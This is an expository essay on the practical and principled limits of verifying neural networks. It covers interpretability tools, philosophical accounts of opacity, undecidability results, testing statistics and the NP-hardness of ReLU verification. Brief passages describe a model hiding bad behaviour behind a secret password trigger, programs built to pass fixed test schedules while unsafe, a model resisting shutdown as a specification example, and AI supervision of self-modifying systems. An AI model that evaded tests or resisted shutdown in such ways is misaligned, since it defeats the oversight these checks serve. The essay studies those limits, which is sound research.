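# Can the workings of neural networks be verified? Practical and principled limits

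## What would it mean to verify a neural network?

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units, and its behavior depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. A training program sets the weights by starting from random values and adjusting them over many examples until the function's outputs are close to the desired ones. To verify a network is to establish that the trained function has some stated property, such as that a smudge on a road sign never changes the label the network gives it, that the network adds numbers by carrying digits, or that it has no aim of deceiving its users. Chip makers and aircraft manufacturers routinely verify their designs. Anyone who has a neural network's file can read every weight in it, but researchers still disagree about how much can be established from those weights.

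Some arguments about verification concern practical opacity and others concern principled unverifiability, and the two are easy to confuse. A network is practically opaque when people fail to understand it because of cost, scale or immature methods, all of which could change. A property of a network is unverifiable in principle if no possible method, or no method of some stated kind, could establish it.

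### Inside a network

The basic unit, a neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results along with a constant, and passes the total through a simple function. A common choice returns the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. With inputs 2 and 3, weights 1 and −0.5, and constant 0.1, the total is 2 − 1.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, which is positive, so the neuron outputs 0.6. This output, called the neuron's activation, changes with the input even though the weights are fixed after training.

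Neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs to the next. The designers choose the number of neurons, their arrangement, the function each one applies and the training method, but they don't specify what the network learns. That depends on the weights, which are set during training, usually by some form of gradient descent. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes gradient descent as a rule for updating the weights step by step so that the error on the training examples falls.

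Most current language models are transformers, a design that works on text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token the model keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, and each layer adds two things to that list. An attention module brings in information from other positions in the text. A multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, is a small block of ordinary neurons that works on each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the layer as follows, leaving out a rescaling step:

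$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$. Because each layer only adds to the stream, the final list equals the starting list plus everything the modules added. Researchers can therefore ask what any single module contributed, but the terms of the sum are not independent causes, because what a late module adds depends on what earlier ones added.

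Someone can have access to all this without understanding it. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, considers a person who has a small image classifier's weights and a new picture. That person can follow the picture through every neuron and predict the label, but still can't say why the network gets such pictures right or how much each neuron mattered. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, makes the same point with an example from the physicist Steven Weinberg. A computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water would produce a huge amount of tape, and nobody could find the temperature or the turbulence in it without already having those concepts.

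Different sets of weights can define the same function. If the ten neurons in a hidden layer are reordered and each keeps its connections, the function doesn't change, and there are 3,628,800 ways to order them. A useful description of the network therefore has to be more abstract than a list of its weights.

### Finding parts with a meaning

Mechanistic interpretability is the field that looks for that higher level by studying how a network's internal computations produce its outputs. Barez and colleagues report that single neurons often respond to several concepts that look unrelated to a person, so many researchers study features instead. A feature is a pattern in the activations, commonly a direction in the space of all possible activations, that researchers take to represent something such as a topic or a plan. One popular explanation for why neurons respond to several concepts is superposition,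 the idea that models represent more features than they have dimensions. The survey treats this as a hypothesis that has not been established for large language models.

A circuit is a part of the network that researchers think produces a particular behaviour. Formally, it is a part of the network's computational graph, with modules or features as nodes and the flow of information as edges. The best-known example is a pair of attention heads (the parallel units inside an attention module) that together continue a repeated pattern. If "Ada Lovelace" has appeared once in a text, the pair makes "Lovelace" more likely after the next "Ada".

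To find features in bulk, researchers train a second network, the sparse autoencoder. It copies a model's activations $h$ by way of a much wider layer $z$ (four to eight times as wide, in the most studied setting) in which only a few units may be active at once. Training minimises

$$\|h - D(z)\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1, \qquad z = E(h)$$

on average over a large body of text, where $E$ encodes the activations and $D$ decodes them again. The first term penalises a bad copy and the second penalises activity in the wide layer, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. Someone, or another model, then looks at the passages that switch each unit on and gives it a name. The name is a further interpretation, which the formula does nothing to guarantee.

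A transcoder learns to predict an MLP's output from its input. It also uses a sparse layer, so researchers can trace features from the input side to the output side. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are both replacement networks, simpler stand-ins for part of a model. Any explanation drawn from them is only as good as its faithfulness, the degree to which it matches what the original model computes.

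Researchers can also use causal intervention, changing an activation while the model runs and observing what changes downstream. This can test whether the model uses a piece of information, which reading activations alone can't show. For example, researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists this among the common gaps between what interpretability papers imply and what their evidence supports. If researchers erase the supposed "blue" feature and the model still talks about blue things as before, the feature may have played no causal role. A positive result has limits too. Barez and colleagues discuss a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing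 requests, and warn that finding it does not show that it is the only or complete way the model represents refusal.

### Three things one might want to establish

A behavioural property depends only on which outputs the network gives to which inputs. The road sign is an example. Write $x_0$ for a clean photograph and $\varepsilon$ for the largest change allowed to any pixel, and the requirement is that

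$$f(x) = \text{"stop" for every } x \text{ such that } |x_i - x_{0,i}| \le \varepsilon \text{ at each pixel } i.$$

An exact statement like this is called a specification. The word "every" makes it hard to verify, because ordinary testing tries only a finite sample. Barez and colleagues conclude that a behavioural test can therefore confirm that a model has a dangerous capability, but not that it lacks one.

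Mechanistic claims are about how the network gets from input to output. Suppose a network adds any two whole numbers below 100. It might hold a table of all 10,000 answers, or it might add the units and carry. A proof that every sum is correct would not show which method the network uses. The method matters for predicting what the network will do with three-digit numbers.

Claims about goals and beliefs are harder still to pin down, because nobody has an agreed specification for them. For example, the claim "this model wants to stay switched on" could become a behavioural rule that the model never acts to prevent a shutdown. But a model could break that rule through clumsiness, or follow it for the wrong reasons. The claim could also become a mechanistic one, that some internal feature represents staying on and steers the choice of actions, but someone would then have to argue that such a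 feature counts as a want. Either version may be worth checking, but a proof would cover only that version, and linking it to the goal would take a separate argument.

In the strict sense, a verifier is a procedure that takes a network and a specification and returns yes or no. Ideally, it is sound (it never approves a network that violates the specification), complete (it never rejects one that meets the specification), and tractable (it runs in feasible time). By convention, time is feasible if it grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

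It is easy to build a verifier with any two of these properties. For example, a network might read handwritten digits from images of 28 by 28 pixels, each with 256 shades of grey. A verifier that rejects every network is sound and fast. One that tries a thousand images and approves the network unless it finds a mistake is complete and fast, but it will approve a network that fails only on other images. One that tries every possible image is sound and complete, but far too slow, because there are about $10^{1888}$ images. The significance of a theorem that no verifier exists therefore depends on which of the three properties it requires.

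Verification also depends on the verifier's access to the model. A verifier with black-box access can only query the model, while one with white-box access can also read and alter its weights and activations.

### Two families of checks

Architectural methods rely on how a system is built or what its parts compute. Most of the tools above are of this kind, and they try to interpret a finished network. Other architectural methods build the network to be interpretable from the start. Developers can force most of its weights to zero during training, so that fewer parts interact. They can also make every decision pass through a fixed list of concepts chosen by people, a design called a concept bottleneck. Barez and colleagues note that accuracy suffers if the list omits something relevant, and that newer versions recover the accuracy by letting through information that nobody can interpret.

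Self-report methods use a model's statements about itself, whether in answers to questions, confessions or written reasoning. They need few resources and work in plain language. Their value as a check on internal states depends largely on whether models have privileged access, meaning better access to their own states than an outside observer could get by inference with the same resources. Some methods combine self-report with reading internals. For example, researchers have fine-tuned copies of a model to describe the original's activations in words, so the evidence about the internals is still a model's report.

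### Four meanings of "cannot be verified"

People who say that neural networks cannot be verified may mean any of four things.

1. Nobody has done it yet. Most circuit-finding methods, according to Barez and colleagues, explain how a model produces one particular token. An account of behaviour that unfolds over a long answer is still hard to produce. Such a claim is *unverified so far*.
2. It costs too much computation. Any programmer could write the check that runs the digit reader on all $10^{1888}$ images, and it would return the right answer to anyone able to wait. The problem is *intractable* by that method.
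3. No algorithm can do it for every case. The standard example is the halting problem: no program can take any program whatever, together with its input, and always say correctly whether it will eventually stop. Plenty of individual programs are easy to settle all the same. The general problem is *undecidable*.
4. The evidence fits several answers equally well. Someone who can only send sums to the adding network gets the same replies from a stored table as from carrying digits. Ten thousand queries use up all the evidence there is and settle nothing. The mechanism is not *identifiable* from that evidence.

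Different things would help in each case. If a check just hasn't been done yet, more work would help. An intractable check may become feasible with a cleverer method, a narrower specification or an easier network, unless someone has shown that every method is slow on some networks, in which case the practical limit starts to become one of principle. Faster computers don't help with an undecidable problem, but restricting the question to a smaller class of systems can. When the evidence doesn't identify an answer, only a different kind of evidence helps. Looking inside the adding network might settle the question, but it might not, because rival claims about the internal parts can fit the same white-box evidence.

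Real obstacles can be hard to sort into these four categories. Barez and colleagues list three limits of mechanistic analysis: explanations are often incomplete, the methods scale poorly, and finding a mechanism does not guarantee control over it. They consider all three open challenges rather than fundamental barriers. That seems a fair reading of the evidence so far on scale, but incompleteness is less clear-cut. If an explanation leaves something out because nobody has looked there yet, more looking will fix it. But if the available experiments would give the same results whether or not a second mechanism existed, the problem is identifiability. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates four common families of interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders and probes, on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and finds that none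 meets all three standards. This, too, could be because the methods are young or because there is a deeper problem.

### What philosophers mean by opacity

Philosophers have studied a related question under the name "opacity". Some of them also use the phrase "in principle", but they usually mean something different by it than a mathematician would.

The standard definitions of opacity come from Humphreys, who was writing about computer simulations. A process is opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent does not then know every element of the process that matters for knowledge. A program can therefore be opaque to a visitor but not to its author, and can stop being opaque to someone as they learn more about it. A process is *essentially* opaque to an agent if the agent's own nature makes it impossible to know all those elements. Simulations are essentially opaque to people because they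 involve more steps than any person or group could follow. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) recounts that Humphreys later described deep networks as having "representational opacity", meaning that nobody can tell how the model represents its subject.

Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, finds the original definition of opacity unclear about which elements of a computation matter. A scientist who divides a climate simulation into a few large steps can know the result of each one, so the simulation isn't opaque. Nobody can know every step if the steps are single additions, but it is doubtful that each addition matters. Durán and Formanek had proposed instead that a computation is opaque if nobody can check its correctness by hand. Beisbart thinks this is still too narrow and prefers to treat opacity as a matter of degree, depending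 on how difficult it is for humans to know and understand why a method's results arise. Beisbart (2026) attributes opacity in machine learning partly to a lack that sounds practical, since researchers don't currently have informative higher-level descriptions of the models. This is similar to the problem with Weinberg's tape.

Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a system carries out, structural transparency is knowing how the code realises that algorithm, and run transparency is knowing what happened on one occasion, with that hardware and that data. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in a balloon-borne telescope, which studying the program will not reveal. Each kind can exist without the others. Developers of neural networks know the learning algorithm and can trace a run of a small network in full, yet lack functional transparency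 about the procedure the network has learned. Creel also separates two obstacles that Humphreys's account tends to merge: checking every step of a long program could take more than a lifetime, and even a checker with unlimited time might not understand how the steps together produce the result.

Søgaard draws a further distinction between two kinds of opacity. A network is inference-opaque if experts cannot tell, on inspection, why in general it gives the outputs it does. It is training-opaque if they cannot explain how its weights came from its training data. Søgaard attributes inference-opacity to size, and training-opacity to learning from small batches of data in an order that affects the result, so even a network with two weights can be training-opaque. Stein and Raidl extend the second idea to the whole course of learning, which involves feedback and is sensitive to the starting weights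 and the data. They argue that some of this opacity may be irreducible, because removing those properties would change how such systems learn. Even if they are right about training, the argument does not carry over to verifying the finished network. If a random number generator happened to produce the same weights without any training, the network would have the same behaviour and mechanisms, and would be exactly as hard to verify.

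Nearly all of these are claims about human limits. Søgaard's definitions refer to expert humans, Creel's refer to skilled makers and users, and Humphreys's essential opacity depends on the nature of the knower. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) calls a system opaque in principle if no human, whether user or developer, is in a position to understand it, and holds that virtually every system trained on large datasets qualifies. Even if that is right, people may still be able to verify some things about those systems. Mathematicians accept the four-colour theorem (four colours are enough for any map), although its proof has more than a thousand cases that a computer had to work through and that no person could have done by hand in a reasonable time.

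Understanding a program also doesn't guarantee that we can verify what it will do. A ten-line program could check each even number above 2 in turn and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Anyone who can program could understand every line. But whether the program ever stops depends on a question Christian Goldbach raised in 1742, and for well over two centuries afterwards, understanding the code perfectly would not have been enough to answer it.

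## Do undecidability theorems rule verification out?

The Goldbach program is one instance of the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve that problem in general. Suppose a program H could. Someone could then write a program D that reads another program's code, uses H to determine whether that program would stop if it ran on its own code, and does the opposite. D loops forever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "never stops". When D runs on its own code, H's output about it is wrong either way, so H can't exist.

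### From halting to forbidden outputs

Let X be some text that a model must never produce. No checker can correctly decide, for every program, whether some input would make it output X, because such a checker could be used to solve the halting problem. To find out whether program A stops on input w, someone could write a wrapper program that ignores its own input, runs A on w with A's output hidden, and then prints X. The wrapper prints X if and only if A stops, so deciding whether it can output X also decides whether A stops on w, which no program can do for every A and w.

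Henry Gordon Rice generalised this argument in the early 1950s. A behavioural property is trivial if every program has it or no program does. Rice's theorem is that for any non-trivial behavioural property, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has it. The proof uses almost the same wrapper, which now waits for A to finish and then behaves like another program, B. If A never finishes, the wrapper never answers. B is chosen so that exactly one of B and a program that never answers has the property, so a checker for the property would reveal whether A stops.

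If some input does lead to X, a search will eventually find it by running the program on every input in rotation, giving each one a little longer every time round. But no general method can confirm that there is no such input.

Rice's theorem also covers only behavioural properties. Gumbau Mezquita relies on it heavily in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), but notes that structural questions, such as whether a program's description has at most 100 states, remain decidable. The claim that a network adds by carrying digits is mechanistic, so the theorem has no direct bearing on it. Critics of interpretability nonetheless sometimes cite the theorem as proof that nobody could ever fully understand a large network.

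### Which transformers can run any program?

Rice's theorem is about Turing machines, idealised computers with an unlimited tape for memory. A class of systems is Turing-complete if, for every function a Turing machine can compute, some system in the class computes it. Researchers have published many proofs that transformers are Turing-complete, and people who argue that nobody can verify language models often rely on these proofs.

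Cui, Wei and He (2026) found in *Position* that most of these proofs let the model's window (the amount of text it can read at once) or its numerical precision grow with the length of the input. The proofs therefore describe a series of ever larger models, not one model that someone could deploy. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) comes closer to a real model, because the precision and the number of parameters stay fixed for any given Turing machine. The window still has to be long enough to hold all the memory the computation needs.

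Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that a single transformer with fixed precision cannot do arithmetic on expressions of unlimited length, even if it can write out its reasoning at any length. At fixed precision, the signals that mark a token's position eventually repeat and very small attention weights round to zero, so the model cannot distinguish some very long inputs.

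The result changes once the model has memory it can rewrite. Qiao and colleagues describe an agent in which one transformer chooses the next step, another carries it out, and simple tools write the result to memory. This agent is Turing-complete even at fixed precision, because each cycle can imitate one step of a Turing machine. They also tested such agents on 1,300 arithmetic expressions against the same models answering in one go. For expressions with 30 operators, the agents were more accurate by 18 to 35 percentage points.

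Cui and colleagues, drawing partly on earlier work by Dale Schuurmans, show that a fixed model's computing power depends heavily on the software around it. The middle column below gives their results, and the other two follow from standard facts about machines with the corresponding amount of memory.

| What happens to text that doesn't fit the window | Computing power | Will this prompt lead to X? | Will any prompt lead to X? |
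|---|---|---|---|
| The model replaces older text with a summary | At most that of a machine with a fixed amount of memory | Decidable | Decidable |
| The window slides along the text and new tokens go at the end | That of a machine with memory proportional to the prompt | Decidable | Undecidable |
| The model reads from and writes to an outside memory | That of any Turing machine | Undecidable | Undecidable |

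If the surrounding software lets the model run Python, the combined system is Turing-complete whatever the network does. The undecidability then comes from Python, and it also applies to ordinary software such as payroll programs.

### One method for all programs, or a proof about one

Even where Rice's theorem applies, it rules out only methods that work for every program. For example, it is easy to prove that a program that prints 0 and stops will never output X. Engineers have proved that a C compiler and an operating-system kernel meet detailed specifications, without needing a method that works for every possible compiler or kernel.

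For a model with a fixed window and fixed precision, the question is decidable in general as well. If the model drops its oldest token whenever the window is full, its state is the content of the window, which has finitely many possibilities. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, use this to treat language models as systems that move between a finite number of states with fixed probabilities. They count about $10^{9632}$ possible transitions for GPT-3. If the model always picks the likeliest next token, every run either stops or returns to an earlier window and repeats from there. A program could therefore run the model on every possible prompt until it stops or repeats a window, and report whether X ever appeared.

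The usual last step in a language model gives every token a probability above zero, so a model that samples freely from those probabilities could in theory produce any text. The specification "never outputs X" would therefore be false of every such model. A usable specification has to limit the probability of X instead, or assume a fixed rule for choosing tokens.

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, find a similar boundary for encoders, transformers that read a text and classify it. They ask whether any input makes the encoder answer yes. This question is undecidable for the idealised encoders common in theoretical work, even if precision grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. It becomes decidable if the input has a maximum length or the encoder computes with a fixed number of bits. They add that undecidability excludes only automatic methods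 that are both sound and complete, so a method that sometimes returns no answer is still possible.

A decidable property can still be infeasible to check. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{5000}$ different prompts of 1,000 tokens. A computer that had tried a billion billion of them a second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than $10^{36}$.

However, some properties can be proved for all prompts without trying each one. Suppose X is a single token. In many transformers, a final rescaling step keeps the last list of numbers within a known size, which limits how high or low any token's score can go. An engineer could subtract enough from X's score that it can never be the highest. A short calculation with the weights would then prove that X is never the model's most likely next token for any of the $10^{5000}$ prompts. This proof is easy because the engineer arranged for it,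 and it is harder to prove things about what a model has learned.

### Agarwal's trilemma

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that even for systems with limited memory, no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable at once. One of the two theorems supporting this trilemma, the "semantic barrier", combines Rice's theorem for Turing-complete systems with the NP-completeness of checking ordinary feedforward networks. Agarwal accepts that language models with fixed context windows and precision are not Turing-complete in the required sense, so for them the barrier rests only on the NP-completeness result.

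The "statistical barrier" is about evidence. A fast verifier can try only a limited number of inputs, and two systems that agree on all of those may differ elsewhere. Agarwal illustrates this with a classifier that takes a number $x$ between 0 and 1:

$$f_\theta(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The classifier counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of the range, which means $\theta$ is at most 0.05. It is aligned with $\theta = 0.04$ and not with $\theta = 0.06$, but these two versions differ only on inputs between 0.04 and 0.06. A verifier that tests the inputs 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 gets the same nine answers from both. To be sound, it has to reject both, so it is incomplete because it rejects an aligned classifier. More generally, $n$ queries leave a gap at least $1/(n+1)$ wide. If the limit for $\theta$ falls in the middle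 of that gap, a sound verifier wrongly rejects aligned classifiers over an interval of $\theta$ values at least $1/(2(n+1))$ wide.

But the verifier in this proof can only query the classifier. A verifier that can read the classifier's one weight, $\theta$, just has to compare it with 0.05, and is sound, complete and fast for the whole family. The black-box verifier does badly only because the proof sets the limit after the verifier has chosen its queries. A verifier that knows the limit is 0.05 can query the classifier at 0.05. The classifier returns 1 if $\theta$ is below 0.05 and 0 if it isn't, so this one query settles every case except $\theta = 0.05$ exactly.

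The argument is much stronger against black-box tests of complicated systems. A language model might behave perfectly unless the prompt contains one particular ten-token password. With 100,000 possible tokens, there are $10^{50}$ possible passwords, and no feasible number of queries is likely to find the right one. The statistical barrier limits testing, but Agarwal presents it as a limit on all fast verification.

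Agarwal's experiment used a verifier that reads weights. The network had two inputs and 32 hidden neurons, and Agarwal trained it to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square region. The verifier, a method called interval bound propagation, uses the weights and the range of possible inputs to calculate a range that must contain every output. It certified up to 49% of the region and failed at 64%. For the whole region, it could guarantee only that the output was at least 0.0002. Agarwal takes this as confirmation of the statistical barrier, but the verifier covered infinitely many inputs without querying any of them. It failed on larger regions because its ranges become looser as the region grows. The network was also only 95% accurate on a grid of test points, so its output may have fallen below 0.5 somewhere, in which case the verifier was right not to certify the whole region.

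The trilemma still holds, because the semantic barrier is enough to prove it. Unless P = NP (unless every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve), no verifier can be sound, complete and fast on all feedforward networks. But Agarwal's claim that the two barriers are independent is wrong. If P did equal NP, a white-box verifier could be sound, complete and fast for the standard specifications, and the shortage of queries wouldn't matter.

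### What testing can show

For someone who can only test, the limits are a matter of arithmetic. Suppose testers run 10,000 independent trials and see no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^{10{,}000} = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{10{,}000}.$$

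If the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03%, a service that answers a billion requests a day could fail 300,000 times a day. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure.

The bound also holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. If the tests sample ordinary conversations, the bound doesn't cover prompts found by an attacker who spends a week looking for one that works. The trials have to be independent too, so ten thousand rewordings of the same question may provide little more evidence than one trial.

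Yao (2025) argues in *The Alignment Trap* that accepting a small error rate doesn't make exact verification easier, because deciding whether a system's error rate is below a given threshold is still intractable in the worst case. Random testing avoids this problem by giving an approximate answer with a small chance of being wrong. It stops helping when the tolerable failure rate is too low for anyone to run enough trials, and Yao expects that rate to fall towards zero as systems become capable of more harm.

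### Systems that change themselves

Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the safety of any one fixed, finite system is decidable, but argues that a general AI would need a guarantee covering every possible finite configuration. Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem makes safety across all those configurations undecidable. A developer about to release one model on known hardware doesn't need such a broad guarantee. A system that rewrites its own code is a harder case, because a proof about the current version may not apply after the code changes.

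Gumbau Mezquita treats self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its successor. Suppose that the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and that a program that never answers counts as unsafe and remains unsafe when modified. Then no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the next modification will change its safety status. The proof applies Rice's theorem again, with "keeps its safety status under this rule" as the behavioural property. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety.

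The undecidability theorem excludes a universal test for lasting safety, but people can still prove that particular systems will stay safe. For example, a safety rule might require a program to answer every question with a whole number other than 13, while each self-modification adds 2 to all the program's answers. A program that always answers 11 is safe now but unsafe after one modification, so the theorem applies, and no algorithm can correctly sort all programs into those that will stay safe and those that won't. But a program that starts out answering 0 to everything will go on to answer 2, then 4, then 6. Its answers never stop changing, but they are always even, so it will never answer 13.

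Gumbau Mezquita also argues that supervision by other AI systems leads to an endless regress. A supervisor that can follow everything a general system does must be just as general, so it needs a supervisor too. The formal version assumes that every supervisor keeps modifying itself, but a developer could freeze the supervisor. A supervisor also doesn't have to follow everything the system does. If the system must supply a proof that each change is safe, a small fixed program can check the proof line by line, though it will block some safe changes because nobody has found a proof for them. Gumbau Mezquita grants that limiting the permitted modifications can avoid the theorem, but says this takes away some of the system's capacity for self-improvement.

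For any testing schedule fixed in advance, Gumbau Mezquita constructs a series of programs that are unsafe at every stage but always pass the tests. Each program is right on the inputs the testers will try and wrong on all others. A single secret test, chosen at random from a much larger range, would probably expose such a program. A program that fails on only one input could survive random tests, but a verifier reading the code might still find the exception.

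### Incompleteness

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues that some safe behaviour is beyond the reach of any fixed system of proof. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity, because a short loop prints them, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity. Hasan encodes an input, the AI system's output and the policy it should follow as one string $x$, and proves that for large enough $n$ no sound formal system can prove any statement of the form

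$$x \text{ complies with the policy, and the complexity of } x \text{ is greater than } n.$$

The argument goes back to Gregory Chaitin. Suppose there were such proofs for arbitrarily large $n$. A program could then list all the proofs in the system until it reached one of this form, and print the $x$ in it. The program would consist of a fixed number of instructions plus the number $n$, which takes about $\log n$ digits to write down. For large $n$ the program is much shorter than $n$, so the complexity of $x$ is less than $n$, and the formal system has proved something false.

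This proof is correct, but it uses nothing specific to compliance. It would work just as well for "$x$ begins with a 1, and the complexity of $x$ is greater than $n$". The unprovable part is the claim about complexity. Hasan nevertheless concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all the compliant cases above a given complexity, which is a claim about compliance alone. Suppose a policy requires a car to brake whenever its speed is above 50. A record might contain a million random-looking pixel values from the camera, a speed of 60 and the output "brake". Its complexity is very high, yet checking compliance takes one comparison. Hasan proposes attaching a proof of compliance to every output, which could work only if compliance is provable in the cases that matter.

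Gödel's incompleteness theorems do show that some facts about individual programs can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, if those axioms are consistent. For example, a program could search for a contradiction in the axioms and stop if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the program will run for ever, but nobody can prove this from the axioms. Logicians design such programs so that their behaviour can't be proved. Nobody has shown that a safety property of any trained network is unprovable in the same way.

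### The best case for pessimism

Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a language model on its own, so a careful case against verification has to rest on cost and on how people use these models. The halting problem is also technically decidable for every program that runs on a laptop, because a laptop is a finite machine, but this doesn't help programmers in practice. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) makes the point precise for transformers with a simplified kind of attention and no limit on input length, and its results carry over to fixed precision. Deciding whether such a model accepts any input at all is possible, but in the worst case it takes an amount of memory that grows exponentially with the size of the model. The shortest input that the model accepts can be doubly exponentially long, growing like $2^{2^N}$, which already has 309 digits when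 $N$ is 10. A cap on input length rules out those extreme inputs, but it can still leave far too many to try.

Agents are even harder to verify. A developer can keep an agent finite by limiting its memory, but even one gigabyte has about $10^{2{,}400{,}000{,}000}$ possible states. The agent can also write new instructions into that memory, so its later behaviour may depend on text written after the check.

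The strongest argument for pessimism about verification is that gradient descent produces a network without producing reasons for its parts that could guide a proof. The engineers who verified a compiler and a kernel knew why each part was there and could turn those reasons into steps of a proof. Rice's theorem does not rule out a proof about a particular network, but there may be no short one, and nothing in the training process helps anyone find one.

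This is a serious argument, although it concerns the effort and methods verification requires more than undecidability. It is also strongest against a verifier that must give the right verdict on every network. Programmers long ago stopped requiring that for every program. The type checkers in many programming languages reject some harmless programs, which programmers then rewrite until they pass. Nobody can rewrite a large trained network line by line, so developers who wanted to take this approach would have to train networks that a verifier can handle.

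## How much computation does it take to prove something about one network?

A proof about a finished network starts from two formulas. One describes a region of inputs, and the other describes outputs that must not occur. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, which applies verifiers to circuits in vision models, define the task as a yes-or-no question about a network $f$:

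$$\text{Is there an input } x \text{ for which } \psi_{\text{in}}(x) \text{ and } \psi_{\text{out}}(f(x)) \text{ both hold?}$$

Any such input is a counterexample, and anyone can confirm it by running the network once. If none exists, the network meets the specification at every point of the region. For the road sign, $\psi_{\text{in}}$ holds if the picture is within $\varepsilon$ of the clean photograph, and $\psi_{\text{out}}$ holds if some other label scores at least as high as "stop".

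### Splitting a network into cases

Consider a network with one input $x$ and two neurons, whose outputs add up to

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is the usual name for the function described earlier that replaces negative totals with zero. Suppose $x$ lies between −1 and 1, and the specification is that $y$ never exceeds 1. This is true because $y$ is the absolute value of $x$, but a verifier has to work it out from the weights.

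The method that needs the least computation is interval arithmetic, which Agarwal's verifier used. If $x$ is between −1 and 1, so is $-x$. Each neuron's output is therefore between 0 and 1, and $y$ is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the specification, because the calculation includes the case where both neurons output 1. That case can't occur, since one neuron outputs 0 whenever the other's output is above 0.

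The verifier can fix this by splitting the region at $x = 0$. To the right of 0, the second neuron outputs 0, so $y = x$, which is at most 1. To the left, the first neuron outputs 0, so $y = -x$, which is also at most 1. Together, these two calculations prove the bound for all of the infinitely many inputs in the region.

Splitting works because a ReLU neuron follows a straight line on either side of zero. Once the verifier fixes a side for every neuron, the whole network is a linear function, and standard software can quickly check whether it violates a linear specification. But the number of combinations to check can double with each undecided neuron, meaning one whose input is positive at some points of the region and negative at others. With 50 undecided neurons there can be up to $2^{50}$ combinations, or about $10^{15}$. A computer that checked a million of them a second would need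 about 36 years, and an image classifier can easily have thousands of undecided neurons.

### Why some networks have to be hard

A cleverer method might avoid most of these cases, but probably no method can do so for every network. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. A problem is NP-complete if proposed solutions are easy to check and a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for every other problem whose solutions are easy to check.

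The proof turns a well-known puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle has variables, each true or false, and a list of conditions such as "a is true, or b is true, or c is false". Each condition lists three options, and at least one must hold. Solving the puzzle means determining whether some choice of values meets every condition, and nobody knows a method that does this quickly for every list.

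To build the network, write 1 for true and 0 for false, so that the option "c is false" becomes $1 - c$. A condition with options $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ then needs a single neuron:

$$t = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3).$$

The value of $t$ is 1 if at least one option holds and 0 if none does. The network adds the $t$ values for all $n$ conditions, so the total is $n$ exactly when every condition holds. The network can therefore output $n$ if and only if the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on every network could solve every such puzzle quickly.

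A network's input can be any number between 0 and 1, including values such as 0.5 that are neither true nor false. Katz and colleagues added neurons to exclude these values, but Sälzer and Lange (2021) pointed out in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* that these neurons fail to exclude 0.5. Sälzer and Lange's replacement uses the same pair of neurons as the example above to compute $|x - \tfrac12| - \tfrac12$, which is zero only if $x$ is 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues also published their own repair. The journal version of Sälzer and Lange's paper, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), shows that the problem is already this hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and also for networks whose weights and constants take only three values (one negative number, zero and one positive number).

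Sälzer and Lange's proof also shows that the difficulty lies in finding which ReLU neurons are on and which are off. Once these are known, linear programming can solve the remaining problem in polynomial time. The whole problem can therefore be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed limit, however many inputs the network has.

If P is not equal to NP, the theorem rules out only a method that gives exact answers for every ReLU network and stays fast as networks grow without limit. It does not establish how hard any one network is to verify. A network with a billion weights could be easy to verify because nearly all its neurons stay active or stay inactive throughout the region of interest, and one with a few hundred neurons could be infeasible to verify.

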